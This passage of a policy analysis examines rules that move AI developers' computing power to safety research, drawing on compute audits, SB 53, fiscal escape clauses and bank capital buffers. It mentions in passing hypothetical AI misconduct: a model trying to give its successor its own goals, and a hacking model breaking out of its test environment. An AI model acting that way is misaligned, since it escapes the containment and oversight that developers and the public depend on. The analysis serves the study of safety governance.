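Putting money out of the developer's reach is probably the strongest protection against a change of mind. American nuclear regulators require power companies to guarantee that they can pay for dismantling their reactors, and many companies do this through trust funds outside their control. A formula adjusts the minimum amount for the costs of labour, energy and waste burial, and the companies report on the funds at least every two years. An AI developer could pay into a similar trust while its models were below the trigger. When the published score crossed the trigger, the trustee would release the money to outside researchers without asking the developer.

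A trust works best for grants, salaries and rented computing power. It can't make a company share its unreleased models or give its safety researchers priority on its computers. Those commitments would also need a contract or a law that guaranteed access.

Liability for harm is a further incentive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that safety laws should not weaken liability, and that liability is not enough on its own. A company that fears a lawsuit may spend more on safety, but it decides how much and when, and courts act only after the harm has occurred.

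### What existing rules require on resources

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law's requirements on resources therefore depend heavily on what each company has written in its framework. A developer that put a release rule in its framework would turn a voluntary promise into one with a legal penalty.

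The penalty is small, however. At Anthropic's rate of spending on computing in the second quarter of 2026, a release of 10 percentage points would have cost about $556 million over the quarter, or $6.1 million a day. A single $1 million fine is therefore about the cost of four hours of compliance. The law may also encourage vague promises, because a company that makes no definite commitments has little to violate. Anthropic supported such state laws but says transparency alone is no longer enough.

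The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a resource requirement. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Signing is voluntary, but it is a way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's binding AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which would outweigh the saving from skipping a release for two quarters. The word "appropriate" is hard to enforce, though, because a regulator would have to show that a share of, say, 6% was too low for a particular model, and there is no agreed way to calculate that.

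In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies are supposed to establish:

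- monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find

All of these layers need people and some need computing power, but they describe functions, and a company could staff each with a large team or a very small one. Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The outside auditor and the board committee could still be useful for a release rule, since they would have to confirm that the developer had moved the resources.

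Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 go further because he wants Congress to legislate. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators are a safety resource in that they give outsiders access. The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer can use a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, citing Reuters, that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment.

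Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers can continue working with the previous model while they wait. Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step.

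Anthropic also moved staff and postponed work without waiting for a law. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had transferred dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. It delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress. No incident caused the delay. This shows the strengths of discretionary policy, since management acted before any harm occurred and can extend the delay. But management can also reverse it, and rivals made no matching commitment. At the ECI's recent pace, a six-week delay is equivalent to about 1.6 points of progress.

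### Auditing computing power

A commitment measured in computing power is easier to verify than most, if someone keeps records. In Dean and Larsen's system, a log would record who ran each job, on which chips and for how long, and which code and data it used. If an AI agent launched the job, the log would include a reference to that agent. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the totals before the company published them.

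The auditor first has to convert different chips to a common unit. Suppose a safety team has ten old chips and a capability team has ten new ones, each three times as fast. The safety team has half the chips but only a quarter of the computing power. If a rule counted chips, or hours on any chip, the company could satisfy it by giving the safety team its oldest machines.

Dean and Larsen would also have the company publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as something other than capability research. The auditor would draw them at random, with larger projects more likely to come up. If a fraction q of the computing power in that category really went to capability research, the chance that the sample includes at least one misclassified project is about

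1 − (1 − q)³⁰.

The chance of drawing at least one misclassified project is 96% if q is 10%, 79% if it is 5%, and 45% if it is 2%. Regular reports would raise that chance further. But drawing a misclassified project is only useful if its description is honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise the misclassification.

Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not work on a company under strong pressure to cheat. Such a company might run work on unlogged machines or describe capability research as something else. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under such pressure. They reached this figure by argument, and an auditor would have to test it inside a real company. Its meaning also depends on what it is a percentage of. If a company reports a safety share of 18%, an error of 6% of that share would put the true share between about 17%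 and 19%, while an error of 6% of the company's total computing power would put it between 12% and 24%.

Penalties for false reports would make the numbers more trustworthy. Dean and Larsen propose including the disclosures in each company's SB 53 framework at first, then moving them to financial statements or another channel with real liability. They expect this to make companies check themselves, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure they were not misleading investors. They concede that executives might still lie, staff might hide things from them, and a company could drift towards whatever the categories reward without anyone intending to deceive.

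Capability research is the most important category and the hardest to define. Dean and Larsen count any gain in capability, so the category includes most experiments on algorithms and data, as well as the internal use of models to help with them. They admit that their definition has many edge cases. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety and also makes a better product. Their definition counts it as capability research. This prevents a developer from counting product improvements towards its safety share, but it also denies developers credit for some of the most useful safety work. An auditor could publish this mixed work as a separate line, so that readers could see how much the total depends on the definition.

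Publishing the research offers another check. The AI Futures Project's floor, as Gan describes it, applies to published safety research, so outsiders can judge whether it is real and other developers can use it. If a company claimed to spend a billion dollars a year on safety but published only three thin papers, outsiders would have reason to doubt the claim. But papers appear months after the experiments, and some work should stay private because it describes weaknesses in current safeguards. A requirement to publish could also push researchers towards results that make good papers and away from security work that will never be published. Confidential review by an outside auditor is probably better for work that has to stay private.

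Other rules need different evidence. According to Gan, an inspector enforcing a pause has to confirm that no computing power is used to train or improve models. For a waiting period like Amodei's, the inspector has to know which model the researchers are using. A risk ceiling is the hardest to check, because someone has to assess the danger itself. A safety share falls in between, because an inspector can count the machine-hours but people can dispute what they were for.

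### What a release adds

Even an honest report that a developer released 10 percentage points of computing power for safety does not show that the rule added 10 points to safety. The amount the rule added, called additionality, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the rule.

Suppose a developer already gives safety 8% of its computing power. When the trigger goes off, the developer creates a new safety budget with an additional 10%. Over the next few months, managers move existing safety projects that use 6 points into the new budget and give the machines those projects had been using to other teams. All the computing power in the new budget goes to genuine safety research, but safety's total share has risen by only 4 points, from 8% to 12%, because the other 6 points replaced computing power that safety already had.

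| Case | Share without the rule | Share with the rule | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing displaced | 8% | 18% | 10 |
| 6 points displaced | 8% | 12% | 4 |
| 6 points displaced, and the developer would have grown to 11% anyway | 11% | 12% | 1 |

In Gan's model, raising safety's share of computing power from 8% to 18% speeds up safety learning by about 28%, while raising it to 12% gives a speedup of only 13%. If audits can be off by 6% of all computing power, outsiders could not be confident that the smaller increase, of 4 points, had happened.

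Public grants have the same problem. Brian Knight found in 2002 that federal highway grants almost completely displaced US states' own highway spending. Sylvain Leduc and Daniel Wilson found little sign of this for the highway grants in the 2009 Recovery Act. That may be partly because the law required governors to certify that their states would maintain their planned spending, but the states were also short of money and the grants were temporary.

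A release rule could include a similar condition. The simplest version sets a minimum for safety's total share across all budgets. If safety must receive 18% of all computing power, moving safety projects from one budget to another doesn't help the developer meet the minimum. But the minimum doesn't show how much the developer would have spent on safety anyway, and managers could still relabel other work as safety.

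The starting level also needs protection from manipulation. If a rule required 10 points more than a developer's share in the month before the trigger, the developer could lower the requirement by letting its share fall beforehand. An average over the previous two years would be harder to manipulate, but developers would have to start publishing their figures long before the trigger. Anthropic's one-week estimate for July 2026 could only be the first entry in such a record.

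Computing power taken from capability research doesn't automatically go to safety either. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that slows down, capability research's share of computing power falls by 45 percentage points, from 64% to 19%. About 32 of those points go to customers, and 7 each to misuse classifiers and to research with minimal effect on capability. That may be a good way to slow AI progress, but a report that mentioned only the 45 points would make the safety budget look much larger than it is.

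The same test applies to staff. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff adds that many people to safety work if the company still hires the safety researchers it had already planned to recruit. If it cancels 60 of those posts because transferred staff have filled them, 100 transfers add only 40 people. An outsider would need the hiring plan and the total number of safety staff before and after the transfer to tell the difference. The net increase doesn't show how much of the new work also makes models more capable.

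## When people should be able to override the rule

Even a carefully designed release rule will occasionally move resources to safety when there is little danger, or fail to move them when there is a lot. People could have the power to override it, but a developer that wanted its chips back could press them to misuse that power. Since the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem with a published formula that they are free to depart from.

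### The bank capital buffer

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks must hold when regulators think risks in the financial system are growing. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. Regulators set the buffer as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total of the bank's loans and investments that counts riskier ones more heavily. In a crisis, they release the buffer so that banks can take losses without cutting their lending.

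The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank regulation. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) supplies a formula. It takes credit to households and non-financial firms as a percentage of national income (GDP) and subtracts the long-term trend of that percentage. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap, g. The suggested buffer is zero if g is 2 points or less and 2.5% if g is 10 or more. In between, it is

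2.5 × (g − 2) / 8,

so a gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. The committee chose the gap because it had given better warning of past banking crises than property prices, bank profits or the other indicators it examined. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a defence of the measure, accepts many of the criticisms but calls it a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

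Even so, the committee told regulators not to follow the formula mechanically. In an invented example, credit is 150, GDP is 100 and the trend is 147%, so the gap is 3 points and the suggested buffer is about 0.3%. A recession then cuts GDP by 5% while credit stays the same. The credit-to-GDP ratio rises to 158%, the gap to almost 11 points and the suggested buffer to the full 2.5%. A regulator who obeyed the formula would order banks to hold more capital during the recession. The trend also captures turning points poorly, and credit can keep growing after a crisis has begun.

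Regulators therefore have to publish the gap regularly but may give more weight to other evidence, provided they explain what they used and how. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) keeps this approach. Regulators still announce buffer increases up to 12 months ahead, while cuts take effect immediately.

Covid-19 was the first large test. According to the Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022), eight of the committee's 27 member jurisdictions had a buffer above zero or had announced one, and seven of them released some or all of it in early 2020. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero. Britain's buffer was 1% and due to reach 2% that December, but the Bank of England cut it to zero and said it expected to keep it there for at least a year. None of these regulators was responding to the end of a credit boom, which is what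 the formula is meant to detect. The collapse in GDP would have tended to raise the buffer the formula suggested.

The effect of the releases is less certain. The Basel Committee found that cuts in capital requirements generally helped banks keep lending during the pandemic, but the evidence for this buffer was weaker. Few countries had one, most of the buffers were small, and governments were supporting borrowers at the same time. Regulators had nothing to release where the buffer was already at zero.

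Many regulators have since decided to require a buffer even when risks look normal. At least 17 jurisdictions had adopted this policy or were introducing it by November 2024, at rates from 0.5% to 2%, according to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024). The policy gives regulators something to release after a shock that no credit statistic could predict, and it allows for errors in measuring risk. Bank of England analysis suggests that Britain would have needed a buffer of 3.5–5% in 2007, well above the formula's maximum. The European Union's central bank and its financial risk board, the ECB and ESRB (2025), reported that European authorities using the policy do not expect it to increase requirements at the peak of the cycle and mostly expect to start building the buffer earlier.

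The AI equivalent would be a base share of computing power that a developer gives to safety regardless of how its models score, which would remain even if the capability indicator failed. But unlike the bank requirement, the AI requirement should be quick to raise and slow to lower. In an emergency, a bank regulator lowers the requirement because banks have already built up the capital, whereas an AI regulator would usually need to raise it.

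### Suspending a budget rule

Governments also limit themselves with fiscal rules, which cap deficits, debt or spending. More than 120 countries had such rules by the end of 2024, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025). Many of these rules have an escape clause that lets a government suspend the limits in an emergency.

Nearly 40% of economies with fiscal rules used an escape clause during the pandemic, compared with 5% in the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Business Post's *Pandemic tests resilience and credibility of fiscal rules* (2022). The share rose partly because several countries wrote their clauses only after 2008. Almost every country with a deficit limit exceeded it in 2020, by an average of 4% of GDP, according to The National's *Debt and deficits forced 40% of global economies to suspend fiscal rules* (2022).

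Governments have found it harder to end a suspension than to start one. The European Union suspended its fiscal limits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and planned to restore them for 2023, but it kept them suspended until the end of that year because of the war in Ukraine and higher energy prices. *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso-Albarran and colleagues, 2025) describes compliance with fiscal rules as mixed. More than two-thirds of countries have revised their rules since the pandemic, often without complying better once the escape clauses expired. Many had no strong mechanism for returning to the limits.

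The IMF's *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks* recommends that the event that triggers an escape clause be outside the government's control and, if possible, defined in numbers. It also recommends that the extra borrowing match what the crisis requires, and that the clause specify who can activate it and set a timetable for returning to the rule. Medas, in *Fiscal Rules and Escape Clauses*, adds that approval by parliament can help ensure that a government uses the clause properly.

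In Germany, an outside body, the Constitutional Court, can enforce such limits. The constitution lets a majority of the members of parliament suspend the borrowing limit in an emergency, and they did so for every year from 2020 to 2023. The government tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The court struck this down in November 2023, partly because the government had not shown a sufficient link between the emergency and the new use of the money. A developer could similarly declare an emergency over cyberattacks, suspend its safety share to free chips for defence, and then keep those chips for its next training run.

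### What a fixed rule costs

The case for overrides depends on how much harm a rule does when its designer has misunderstood the problem. Gan tests one case, in which a regulator has to fix constant shares of computing power for capability research, safety and customers before finding out how safety research works.

Gan considers 13 possibilities, which he calls technologies. Safety research might be a quarter, half, or one and a half times as productive as in his main case. It might become more productive as models improve, or its findings might protect less well against stronger models. Danger might continue after the period he studies. Three of the 13 include spillover, meaning that each unit of computing power spent on safety advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research does.

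The chosen shares must respect the limits on delay and on customers' losses in all 13 cases. For each case, Gan then calculates

loss = risk of catastrophe under the fixed rule − lowest risk available to a regulator who knew the technology.

He picks the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. In the main version, customers may lose 11.5% of the value of their services and can later use every chip that capability research frees. Under these assumptions, the rule gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers.

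| How safety research works | Risk at full speed | Risk under the fixed rule | Loss from not knowing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.0 |
| Full danger continues after the period | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.0 |
| Spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| Spillover, and learning grows with total computing power | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

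In the ten technologies without spillover, the loss is at most 0.28 percentage points at all three limits on customers' losses that Gan tried. With spillover, the worst loss is 5.9 points at the 11.5% limit and higher at the larger limits.

The difference arises because, without spillover, the productivity of safety research has no effect on when capabilities arrive or on what customers lose. The regulator therefore knows in advance which shares keep customers' losses within the limit, and the best of these is nearly the same in every case. Spillover changes which shares meet the limit. By Gan's formula, the extra safety computing power speeds up capability research by about 2%, which ends the 18-month period roughly six days early. Customers get better models and the freed chips sooner, so they lose less than the limit allows. A regulator who knew this would devote more computing power to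 safety, up to that limit.

Most of the 5.4 points in the spillover row are a reduction in risk that the fixed rule fails to achieve. Spillover raises the risk under that rule by only 0.6 points, from 58.1% to 58.7%, but an informed regulator could have lowered it to about 53.2%. In this model, the better response to learning that safety work is advancing capability is to increase the safety share, though an official might be tempted to cut it.

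The risk can be large even when the fixed rule loses little. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the fixed rule is the best constant rule available, but catastrophe is still almost certain. Gan also compares the fixed rule only with other constant shares. Front-loading the safety work gains 6.7 points in his main case, far more than knowing the technology does in any of the ten cases without spillover. He holds fixed how danger grows with capability and how quickly the returns to extra safety computing power diminish. His model also leaves out rivals that react, faulty indicators and dishonest developers, which are among the main reasons someone might want an override.

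Within those limits, the results give little support for letting people change the safety share whenever research seems to be going well or badly, and more for a scheduled review of spillover from safety research to capabilities. The AI Futures Project suggests a version in which outside auditors would estimate how much a company could gain from the capability insights in its safety research, and the government would adjust the compute floor in response.

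### A risk limit set by assessors

The AI Futures Project would ideally go much further and regulate risk directly. Several outside organisations would have employee-level access to each frontier developer, and each organisation would estimate the existential risk from the developer's planned work over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every developer, and require it to stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

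A rule based on assessors' risk estimates allows responses that a fixed share of computing power does not. If a company caught a model trying to give its successor the model's own goals, assessors could raise their estimates until the company withdrew the model. Companies would have a reason to use a safer type of model even if it needed ten times the computing power, and they could advance faster when they had strong evidence of safety. A developer that commits a fixed 25% of its computing power to safety gets no reward for any of these steps.

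The 1% is an example, derived from a period of 18 months and three companies. If each ran a 1% risk every month and the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe over the period would be

1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%.

That is close to the 40% the group thinks such a system might achieve. But if the limit slowed development and stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60%. The government would have to lower the limit as the period grew longer, or limit the total risk as well.

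The group acknowledges that companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and that it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this. A badly run system could displace simpler rules that are harder to manipulate. The assessments might also do little for long-term research, because assessors would be judging near-term risk. The group also worries that a government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that nobody could easily prove the bias. Requiring every developer to devote the same share of computing power to safety leaves less room for this, and a false figure is easier to expose.

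The result also depends on how the government combines estimates. Suppose five assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 1.3% and 1.4%. The average is 1.04%, so the company is over the limit. If it persuades the most optimistic assessor to say 0.1%, the average falls to 0.96% and the company passes. The median stays at 1.2%, which is still over the limit. Using the median protects better against one captured assessor, but it would also screen out a warning from one who had found something alarming that the others had missed.

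Assessors could work alongside a fixed rule, with the power to release extra safety resources before the indicator reaches its trigger but not to reduce the base share. If a company pressured them, the public could then lose the extra protection but not the minimum that the base share provides.

### Four ways to limit an override

A hypothetical developer has a safety share of 8%, which rises to 18% when the Epoch Capabilities Index reaches 190. The index is rising by 14 points a year.

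In the false alarm, the index reaches 190 mainly because of better mathematics scores, and outside testers find no increase in dangerous abilities. If nobody can override the rule, the extra 10 points of computing power stay with safety for 12 months, until the models have passed their safety tests. In the missed danger, the index is at 184 when an unreleased model built for hacking breaks out of its test environment. The rule would not release any extra computing power to safety for another five months.

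The table assumes that the regulator notices each error immediately and that a second body, where the design has one, takes two months to decide.

| Design | False alarm | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| No override | Extra share lasts 12 months | Release comes 5 months late |
| Regulator can raise the share alone, but needs consent to cut it | Lasts 2 months | Immediate release |
| Regulator can do either, for 3 months at a time | Ends immediately, returns after 3 months unless renewed | Immediate release, lapses after 3 months unless renewed |
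| Regulator can do either, but must publish reasons | Ends immediately | Immediate release |
| Both changes need a second body's consent | Lasts 2 months | Release comes 2 months late |

Requiring only published reasons looks best here because the regulator is right both times. Suppose instead that the developer convinces the regulator that a real alarm is false. If the regulator only has to give reasons, safety loses the 10 points immediately and gets them back only when critics win the argument. With an expiry date, it loses them for three months. If a cut needs consent, the second body has two months to find the mistake while the resources stay where they are.

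A missed danger probably does much more harm than a false alarm, which favours making the share spent on AI safety easy to raise and hard to cut. But the share may then rise after every scare and seldom come down. A regulator who can raise it alone could also use that power against a company the government dislikes.

Expiry dates work better for cuts than for releases. A mistaken cut ends by itself when it expires, but in the missed-danger scenario the emergency release would lapse two months before the index reached 190. An emergency release should therefore last until the models pass their safety tests. Renewals also need a limit, because the European Union's experience suggests that new reasons to extend a suspension are easy to find.

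Giving reasons takes little time. Bank regulators publish the formula's result beside their own decision, and this practice would suit AI well. Outsiders could see that the index implied 18%, that the regulator chose 8%, and why. But an explanation of the hacking model could help attackers, so the regulator might publish a summary immediately and the technical details once developers had fixed the weakness.

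Requiring consent for every override would be too slow when the rule has missed a danger. At its recent pace, the index rises about 2.3 points in two months, and if the second body could not agree, the developer would stay at 8% until the index reached 190.

These designs can work together. The regulator could immediately raise the share by up to 10 percentage points for every developer whose models showed the same ability, and publish its reasons. The increase would lapse after two months if the second body voted against it, which offers some protection against political abuse. A cut would need consent beforehand, would last three months with one renewal, and could never take the share below 8%. In the false alarm, if the cut was renewed once, the extra share would apply for six months instead of 12, two before the cut and four after it. In the missed danger, the increase would move resources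 immediately.

The second body should not depend on the regulator or the developers for its members or its budget. Almost half the countries with fiscal rules have a fiscal council, an independent watchdog that monitors compliance, and a legislature could set up something similar for AI. Its members would need to see the auditors' evidence, including results for unreleased models. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A model that broke out of a test without endangering anyone might not meet that definition, so a release rule would need its own, broader reporting requirement.
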